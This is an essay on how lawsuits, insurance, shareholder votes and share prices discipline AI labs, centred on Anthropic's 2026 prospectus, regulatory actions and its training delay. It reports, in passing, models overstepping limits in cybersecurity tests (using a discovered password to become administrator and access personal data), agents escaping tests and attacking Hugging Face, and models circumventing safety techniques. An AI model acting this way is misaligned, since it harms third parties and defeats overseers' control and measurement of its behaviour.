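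Investors can sue a company for describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its parent, Alphabet, then told investors in a quarterly report that its risks had not materially changed. The share price fell after The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw. Shareholders sued, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. Investors could make the same argument against a lab that warned its models "could" escape control after one already had.

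Securities law protects investors rather than the public, so someone injured by a model would have to sue under negligence or product liability law. Securities law also requires a company to disclose a danger but not to remove it, so a lab that barely tested its models could comply by accurately saying so. Because the company pays the damages, a shareholder lawsuit mostly moves money from its current shareholders to people who bought while the share price was inflated.

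### The risks in Anthropic's prospectus

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, over four times the length of Meta's. Length alone is a poor measure of danger or candour, since the risk section for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, runs to 50,400 words.

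The most quoted sentence reports concerns, including some "within our organization", that AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz objected that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary ones. Anthropic is more specific about what its models already do:

- **Loss of control.** Four models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, Mills reports. One used a password it had discovered to become an administrator, then changed settings and accessed somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.
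- **Models doing safety research.** Claude writes a growing share of Anthropic's code and does more of its research, including research on safety. A misaligned model could therefore undermine the work meant to detect its faults. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques. Anthropic warns that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result".
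- **Politics.** Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic is fighting this in court, but it warns that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection however the case ends.
- **Insurance.** The filing says that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be unable to cover a catastrophe.

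The second of these matters most for market discipline, because if Anthropic becomes less able to tell whether its models are safe, investors who rely on its reports will know even less. The Pentagon dispute shows that a lab can also lose business by refusing to do something it considers dangerous.

Anthropic warns investors that it may delay, restrict or cancel a model that needs more testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It also warns that its models may improve faster than its safety measures. Neither warning commits the company to choosing caution or speed. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models. An investor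 who follows that advice may see a safety delay mainly as a threat to revenue.

### Whether warnings change what a lab does

A warning can protect Anthropic without making Claude safer. Investors will struggle to claim that the company misled them about a danger it described at length, so its lawyers have a reason to list all the dangers, regardless of what managers do about them. Investors ordered far more shares than Anthropic was selling, so the warnings evidently didn't deter many of them.

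This protection has limits. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). The words "have been" help it avoid Alphabet's mistake. To write such a sentence, lawyers have to ask engineers what has gone wrong, which may improve a lab's records and alert directors to problems. The effect was probably modest at Anthropic, which had already spoken publicly about many of these dangers. A more secretive lab might have to reveal more.

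Candour can also increase a lab's legal risk. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Less than three weeks after the filing, four nonprofits cited AI executives' warnings in a lawsuit. The State of AI observes that playing down the danger carries a different risk, because Anthropic's staff may publicly contradict the filing. A lab could respond to both risks by discouraging staff from speaking, which would give outsiders less information without making the models safer.

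Chakravorti's main complaint is that the prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but not its risks to everyone else. He compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled in a research collaboration with Oxfam. The filing mentions excessive reliance on AI once and never mentions workers losing their skills. He wants Anthropic to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement", building on the periodic report that Delaware law already requires from public benefit corporations. This would give the public more information, but by itself it would not give injured people a new right to sue.

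### Lawsuits and investigations in 2026

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, sent document demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Each was more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). On 26 October, the day Anthropic's prospectus became public, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the investigation could bring significant costs and change how the company designs its models.

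The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It usually seeks an order restricting future conduct, and a company that violates the order can face heavy penalties, such as the $5 billion Facebook paid in 2019. The investigation therefore poses little immediate threat to the labs' cash, but an order could affect how they test and market models for many years.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), alleges that about 700 AI agents attacked the site over two and a half days. The state also alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models during testing, ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026)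 reports that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents.

OpenAI responded that California's lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also faces lawsuits from at least eight other states over alleged harm to ChatGPT users, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

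In their lawsuit, filed on 12 November, the nonprofits ask a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that developing superintelligence, or AI that improves itself, is an unlawful business practice. No court has ruled on this theory. If the plaintiffs won, the order would threaten the labs' future profits far more than an ordinary fine would.

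Labs can also be sued over slowing development. A September antitrust lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to do so, to the detriment of paying subscribers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Because the accusation concerns an agreement, it would not apply to a lab that slowed down on its own.

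### How the sums compare with the labs' money

The largest payment so far is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a company deliberately copies without permission. The case involved about 480,000 works, so Anthropic could in theory have owed more than $70 billion.

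California seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company, for every proven violation. It also seeks restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. The total penalty depends mostly on what a court counts as a violation.

| Claim | Sum | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | 1.1% of its cash and short-term investments in September 2026 |
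| California's penalties, if each of 80 incidents is one violation by each defendant | $400,000 | About five minutes of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue |
| California's penalties, if one defendant misled 10 million users and each counts | $25 billion | Two and a half quarters of OpenAI's revenue |
| Anthropic shareholders' claim in the invented example | $22.5 billion | 17% of its September cash and short-term investments |

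The third row is an extreme case, because judges can reduce penalties they consider excessive. California won $302 million from Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, in a case where the courts counted many thousands of separate communications.

When Anthropic agreed to the copyright settlement, the payment equalled about 12% of the $13 billion funding round it had just announced. Anthropic has since raised money so quickly that it could easily absorb a payment of that size, so the same legal threat would now deter it less. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without a limit.

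The authors could identify the copied books, and the law set damages for each one. Victims of an AI accident might lack these advantages. A person harmed in a cyberattack would have to show that a particular model was involved and that better testing would have prevented the attack. The threat of damages is therefore strongest for harms that are easy to trace.

### When insurance makes a firm safer

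Insurance can make the insured less careful because the insurer pays for accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for an AI insurance company, but the company did not fund the research.

In a hypothetical example, an accident would cause $10 billion of harm, and a $50 million precaution would cut its yearly probability from 2% to 1%. The lab is liable for all the harm it causes.

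| Lab's position | What the precaution saves it | Lab's choice |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, $20 billion of assets | $100 million | Takes the precaution |
| Full insurance at a fixed premium | Nothing | Skips it |
| No insurance, $2 billion of assets | $20 million | Skips it |
| Full insurance at a premium that matches the risk | $100 million | Takes the precaution |

The lab with $2 billion is judgment-proof, so it ignores most of the harm. If the law required it to buy full insurance, an insurer that priced the risk correctly would make the lab take the precaution. This works only if the insurer can estimate how likely the accident is and check that the lab keeps its safeguards in place.

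Insurers can inspect a company, set safety conditions, make it pay part of each loss, and refuse claims after gross negligence. Some also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules. But competing insurers may charge too little to win customers, or encourage clients to complete checklists and hide damaging information.

Trout expects insurance to add little for small accidents that hurt a firm's own customers, because they can already punish the firm by leaving. It could add most for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, where customers apply little pressure and managers are likely to be overconfident. Yet these are also the accidents that insurers find hardest to cover, especially in AI:

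- There are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium.
- A lab may replace its models several times during a one-year policy, so an inspection soon goes out of date.
- Thousands of customers can use the same model. If one flaw hurts them all at once, premiums from the lucky ones cannot pay the claims of the rest.
- An insurer can lose no more than the policy limit or its own assets. If it covers $20 billion, it has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $20 billion or $10 trillion.

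Human extinction would leave nobody to make a claim.

Trout doesn't expect an adequate insurance market to develop without government help. He proposes a law requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through one specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The law would prohibit pure captives, insurers owned by the company they insure, because they provide little outside scrutiny.

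US nuclear power offers a partial model for insuring AI labs. Reactor operators buy about $500 million of commercial cover for each site. If an accident causes more damage than that, they must all contribute to a pool worth roughly $16 billion, so each has a reason to care how safely the others operate. AI labs that insured each other through a mutual would have a similar reason to watch their rivals. But the mutual would need to limit its cover, and the worst AI disasters could far exceed that limit.

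### Exclusions and the labs' search for cover

Insurers have been trying to limit their exposure to AI-related claims. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude such claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. A business that cannot insure against a model's mistakes may spend less on AI or ask the lab to cover the losses, which could put some pressure on labs.

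The labs have also had trouble getting insurance. By October 2025, OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which relays the Financial Times. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that sources disagreed about the exact amount. The $300 million was a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. In *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, said the industry lacked the capacity to cover AI developers and could not afford a mistake that became a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

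A year later, Anthropic was still warning that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Sellers adds that insuring its directors was becoming more expensive and that its insurance had not covered the whole copyright settlement.

OpenAI considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims. Self-insurance avoids moral hazard, since the lab bears its own losses until its assets run out. But then no insurer inspects the lab or charges it more for weak safeguards. Investors would have to do that work themselves, and their money would pay for accidents if they failed.

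### Shareholder votes on AI

At a listed company's annual meeting, shareholders can also ask it to change its conduct. Most AI proposals ask for a report, and the board can usually ignore the result even if a majority votes in favour. Votes at the large technology companies between 2019 and 2024 give an idea of how much support these proposals attract.

| Company and date | Proposal | Votes in favour |
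|---|---|---|
| Amazon, May 2019 | Stop selling facial recognition to governments unless the board finds it safe for civil rights | 2.4% |
| Amazon, May 2019 | Study the technology's effects on civil rights | 27.5% |
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | About 21% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | Create a board committee on AI | About 10% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | About 17% |
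| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | About 18% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on the sources of AI training data | About 36% |

All of these proposals failed. The totals at Meta and Alphabet understate outside investors' support because the founders control most of the votes. The 17% support at Meta was at least two-fifths of the votes Mark Zuckerberg did not control, and the 18% at Alphabet was more than a third of those Larry Page and Sergey Brin did not control.

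Amazon's two votes suggest that investors are much more willing to request information than to restrict a product. None of the proposals in the table involved delaying a frontier model or testing it for longer, so the results provide little evidence of how shareholders would vote on the pace of the race.

Amazon and Microsoft later did something close to what shareholders had asked for, but other pressures explain the changes at least as well. Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition in June 2020, a year after its shareholder votes, during nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Microsoft published its first annual report on responsible AI in May 2024, five months after the misinformation vote, but it had promised the White House such a report before the vote.

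Companies gained more freedom to leave shareholder proposals off the ballot for the 2026 season. In November 2025 the US securities regulator announced that it would stop reviewing most requests to exclude them, so a company could omit a proposal without the regulator's view on whether the company had good grounds, though the shareholder could still sue. Vote counts from 2026 therefore exclude any proposals that companies left out.

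Anthropic has not yet held an annual meeting as a listed company. When it does, its co-founders will have enough votes to defeat a safety proposal even if every outside shareholder supports it.

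## How share prices and funding rounds respond to accidents, launches and safety delays

Shareholders who cannot win a vote can still sell, and if enough of them do so after an accident, the share price falls. Managers who own shares or want to issue more therefore have a reason to prevent another accident. Economists measure such reactions with event studies, which compare a share's return after some news with the return expected without it. Before 2026 they could apply this method to OpenAI and Anthropic only indirectly, through the share prices of suppliers and backers. Anthropic got its own share price when it listed on 19 November, and eleven days later it announced a delay to its next model for safety reasons.

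### How an event study works

Most shares rise and fall with the market, so researchers first remove the part of a day's movement that the market explains:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return).

Here a is the share's average return on a day when the market doesn't move, and b measures how strongly the share normally follows the market. Researchers usually estimate both from several months of trading before the news.

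Suppose a is 0 and b is 1.5, and the share falls 8% on a day when the market falls 2%. The market's drop alone would account for a 3% fall in the share, so the abnormal return is −5%. If the company was worth $200 billion, the news cost its shareholders about $10 billion.

An abnormal return of −5% could also be due to chance. Researchers therefore compare it with how far the share's returns typically differ from the prediction (the standard deviation), and they usually want an abnormal return about twice that size before they rule out chance. A fall of five percentage points is almost certainly a reaction to something if the typical difference is one point, but it could easily be chance if the typical difference is six.

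Even a large abnormal return identifies its cause only if the news surprised investors and nothing else important happened to the company at the same time. The method also measures what shareholders expect to lose, which may be much more or much less than the harm to other people.

### What accidents cost shareholders in other industries

In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988), Borenstein and Zimmerman studied serious accidents at US airlines between 1960 and 1985. On the first trading day after an accident, the airline's shares fell by about 1% more than expected. Many airlines of the time were worth only a few hundred million dollars, so a typical loss was a few million. Even at $1 million a life, a crash that kills 100 people does $100 million of harm. Borenstein and Zimmerman concluded that shareholders lost much less than society did, probably because insurers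 paid most of the claims.

Owners of chemical companies seem to lose more. In *How does the stock market respond to chemical disasters?* (2010), Capelle-Blancard and Laguna examined 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries between 1990 and 2005. The companies lost an average of 1.3% of their value within two days. The loss grew by $164 million for each casualty and by $1 billion if the explosion released toxic chemicals. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules, so by that measure shareholders lost more than the victims did.

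BP's shareholders also paid heavily for the Deepwater Horizon disaster. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig killed 11 workers and began an oil spill that lasted almost three months. BP's share price hardly moved the next day, because investors did not yet know how much oil would escape. By late June the shares had lost more than half their value, roughly $100 billion, though they recovered about half of that loss by the end of the year. BP later put its total costs at about $65 billion. Economists who surveyed American households estimated that the public would have paid $17 billion to prevent the damage to nature, which does not include the deaths or the losses to fishing and tourism.

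After the Deepwater Horizon spill, BP replaced its chief executive and created a safety division with the power to intervene in its operations. This is roughly the pattern that would show markets disciplining companies, in which an accident costs owners more than its direct cost and managers then take more care. But the law made BP pay, and BP had the assets to do so. An expensive explosion at BP's Texas City refinery five years earlier had also not been enough to prevent the spill.

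Cyberattacks are closer to the accidents that labs have had so far. Kamiya and colleagues (2021), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms*, found that when attackers stole customers' financial data, shareholders lost far more than the direct costs of the attack. The companies then cut their chief executives' bonuses and improved their risk management. But those companies were the victims. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the stolen access and disruption harmed Hugging Face rather than OpenAI, so OpenAI's owners had less to lose.

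### Bard, DeepSeek and earlier model launches

On 8 February 2023 Reuters reported that an advertisement for Google's new chatbot, Bard, contained a false claim about a space telescope. Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% that day, cutting the company's value by about $100 billion. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of mostly technology shares, fell 1.7%, so Alphabet's abnormal return (its return relative to the index) was about −6%.

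Investors probably sold because they feared that Google was falling behind, not because it had been careless about the truth. Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before, and a Google event in Paris on the day of the fall disappointed analysts. Google opened Bard to the public six weeks later, and in April it merged its two main AI research groups to move faster. It had been hurrying since the release of ChatGPT, so the fall doesn't explain its haste, but a fall of this kind gives a company no reason to slow down.

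Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025, after the Chinese lab DeepSeek showed that it could build a strong reasoning model with relatively few chips. The loss of almost $600 billion in market value was then the largest in a single day for any company. The shares regained about 9% the following day. Investors were reacting to what the model implied about demand for chips, not to an accident. It is difficult to separate the effect of this news from wider market movements. DeepSeek had released the model a week earlier, so it is unclear when investors understood its significance. Nvidia was also such a large part of the Nasdaq that its fall dragged down the index used to estimate how its shares would otherwise have moved.

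Model launches may also affect bond prices. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined US bond yields around major releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In standard economic theory, people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or expect the world to end, so yields rise. The fall in yields suggests that the launches made investors expect slower growth or consider extreme outcomes, good or bad, less likely. It offers no sign that bond investors took new models as a warning of catastrophe. The evidence is weak, however, because there were few launches and bond yields respond to news about the whole economy.

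### Anthropic's first week of trading

Anthropic's shares had moved sharply before the company said anything about a delay. They rose 17% on their first day of trading to just over $97, even though US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The next morning they fell as much as 12%, to $85.12.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Slide 12% as AI Stock Rout Spreads Across Global Markets* (2026) attributes the slide to high valuations and doubts about whether spending on AI would pay off. Dina adds that investors were worried about Nvidia after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, left, and about Apple's plans for its own AI agent. Analysts explaining the slide said nothing about the safety of Anthropic's models. Taiwan's main index lost 6.7% and South Korea's 5.5% on the same day.

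The banks that ran the offering had also stopped supporting the price. Banks normally sell more shares in an IPO than the company has issued, and if the price drops they buy some back in the market, which supports the price. Anthropic's banks bought all the extra shares from the company instead, so they no longer needed to buy any in the market. During the following week the price fell as low as $73.85, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

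The shares then recovered, rising 10.98% on Friday 27 November, their largest daily gain since the listing, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) reports. The table compares the large movements with those of the Nasdaq Composite. The difference is the simplest abnormal return, which assumes that a is 0 and b is 1.

| Date | Anthropic | Nasdaq Composite | Difference | Main news |
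|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November, morning | −12% | −2.9% | −9.1 points | Worldwide fall in technology shares |
| 27 November | +11.0% | +2.3% | +8.7 points | General rise in share prices |
| 30 November | +15.9% | +1.5% | +14.4 points | Training delay and a report about cryptography |

### The training delay of 30 November 2026

On Monday 30 November, Dario Amodei published an essay announcing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Training would start in January instead of November, or later if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)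 from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well it follows human intentions and values.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help develop the next one.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. They closed at $106.45, up 15.9% and above $100 for the first time. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026), a South Korean report, says the day's trading added about $190 billion to the company's market value. It mentions two explanations: the safety measures had increased trust in Anthropic, and investors were buying shares that had looked cheap since falling below the offering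 price.

If the first explanation is right, this is the best evidence so far that investors will reward a lab for slowing down. But several other things could explain what happened that day.

The most important is cryptography. Over the weekend, rumours had spread in the industry that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to defeat encryption, though some experts thought the claims were exaggerated. 정 cites a Reuters report that the company had found a weakness in a form of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Investors were clearly trading on the subject, since shares in the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks rose 11.9% and 10.1%. They may have bought Anthropic's shares because its models suddenly looked more powerful, which would be nearly the opposite of rewarding caution.

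Amodei's essay was out by the time the market opened, and the shares rose about another 8% after the opening jump. If traders understood the essay immediately, something else must have caused the later rise, but they may have needed longer to absorb more than 4,000 words.

Even if Anthropic's shares normally moved three times as much as the Nasdaq, the general market would account for only about 4 of the 16 points. Alphabet's 7.4% rise that day doesn't help to separate the explanations, because Alphabet competes with Anthropic and could benefit from the delay, but is also a large shareholder in the company.

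The shares had also traded for only six days, far too few to estimate how they normally behave. On three of those days they had moved by more than 10% at some point. Only about 8% of the company's shares were free to trade, so a modest number of buyers could move the price a lot. If Anthropic's shares typically differ from their predicted return by 8 percentage points a day, an abnormal return would have to reach about 16% to be distinguishable from chance, and 14.4% falls just short. The shares had risen almost 9 percentage points more than the Nasdaq on the previous trading day, before the announcement.

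Some of the news may also have been old. On the day of the listing, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported that, according to the prospectus, Anthropic had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month, also to guard against theft. If that was the same delay, careful investors had known about most of it for eleven days, and the reaction on 30 November must have been to the rest of the essay.

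Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei asked lawmakers to require independent testing and to make every lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. A law like that would also slow Anthropic's competitors, so its shareholders might prefer it to a delay at Anthropic alone.

### How much a six-week delay should cost shareholders

Suppose the delay pushed back all of Anthropic's future profits by six weeks and changed nothing else. If investors wanted a return of 10% a year, the company would lose about 1.1% of its value, or around $16 billion at the offering's $1.5 trillion valuation.

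The true cost of the delay could be lower. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the company continued its smaller research projects, which Amodei expected to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Customers also kept access to all existing models. But the cost could be much higher if rivals used the six weeks to take the lead. Amodei called the delay "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

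A single announcement that lowered the share price by 1.1% would be indistinguishable from normal variation if the share's daily return typically deviates from its expected value by 8 percentage points. Researchers would need more than 200 similar announcements to detect the loss reliably. They will therefore be able to tell from event studies of Anthropic whether investors consider a safety delay disastrous long before they can tell whether investors mildly like or dislike one.

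The evidence from 30 November helps with the first point. If investors had thought the delay would cost the company a fifth of its value, the other news would have had to raise the price by more than 40% to produce that day's result, which is hard to believe. They evidently tolerated a six-week delay at a lab with plenty of cash and a strong set of models already on sale. It is unclear whether they would tolerate six months, or a delay at a lab that was losing money. Amodei and his co-founders control the company, so he could have announced the delay whatever shareholders thought. The rise in the share price may make it easier for him to announce another.

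### The planned European investigations

Anthropic's shares continued to rise in early December, gaining 8.3% on 3 December to close at a record (每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026)). Cryptography was in the news again, as US agencies said that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to current encryption (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026)). Index funds may also have influenced the price, because they would have to buy the shares when the company joined the Nasdaq 100 on 21 December.

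The next day Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over AI agents that had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, and the Commission was still assessing the labs' replies to its October questions (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

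Anthropic's shares fell sharply that day, but apparently before investors had heard about the EU investigations. The shares reached $124.17 soon after the market opened and dropped to $114.44 by 9:47 a.m. in New York, 5.45% below the previous close, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*. News of the investigations seems to have come out around 1 p.m., when 东方财富网's *Anthropic与OpenAI因AI智能体逃逸问题面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) relayed it to Chinese readers. Someone looking only at the date could therefore mistake the fall for a reaction to the investigations.

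Commercial news explains the day better. OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target, after customers responded coolly to its latest model, GPT-6.2. Shares in its suppliers fell sharply, and Oracle's reached their lowest price in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Nvidia lost 7.8%, partly because it was expected to file its accounts late. Most shares outside technology rose, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026), so investors were worried about AI in particular. A model that disappoints customers can evidently hurt share prices across the industry within a day.

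Investors had little financial reason to react as strongly to the European news. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. At Anthropic's third-quarter sales pace, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, or 0.14% of the company's value at the offering. Even if a fine of that size were certain, its effect on the share price would be too small to distinguish from ordinary movements. An order that limited what Anthropic could sell in Europe would matter much more to shareholders.

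### Private valuations after scandals

A private lab has no daily share price, so a scandal can affect its valuation only when it next raises money. By then the lab may have grown so much that nobody can tell what the valuation would have been without the scandal. New investors can also demand hidden concessions, such as the right to get their money back before other shareholders do. The lab can then announce the same valuation as before even though investors have become more cautious.

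Given those limits, investors did not obviously punish the lab in any of the known cases. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in posts on X. Within days, news outlets reported that SpaceX had agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI, which it did not yet own.

A more serious scandal began at the end of that year, when users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real women, and in some cases children, without their consent. Officials in Europe and Asia demanded explanations. On 6 January 2026, while the scandal was still growing, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, a third more than planned, at a reported valuation of about $230 billion. Four weeks later SpaceX bought the company in a deal that valued it at $250 billion.

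Neither price is a reliable measure of how investors reacted to the scandal, because investors had probably agreed to the January terms before it broke and Musk controlled both sides of the SpaceX deal. Still, no investor is known to have withdrawn from the January round, and it closed at more than its original size. As with Cruise's driverless cars, governments acted before investors visibly did. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and regulators elsewhere had opened investigations, before xAI restricted the chatbot's image tools in January.

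Investors also valued OpenAI more highly in November 2026 than in March, although its models had broken into Hugging Face in July.

Anthropic is a different kind of test, because its dispute with the Pentagon arose from its refusal to relax its limits on military use. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026, shortly before the government designated it a supply-chain risk, and at $965 billion by June. Its sales were growing so quickly that they could have hidden a substantial penalty for the dispute. But a lab growing that fast can lose a large customer over a principle and still raise money at a higher valuation, just as xAI could withstand a scandal.
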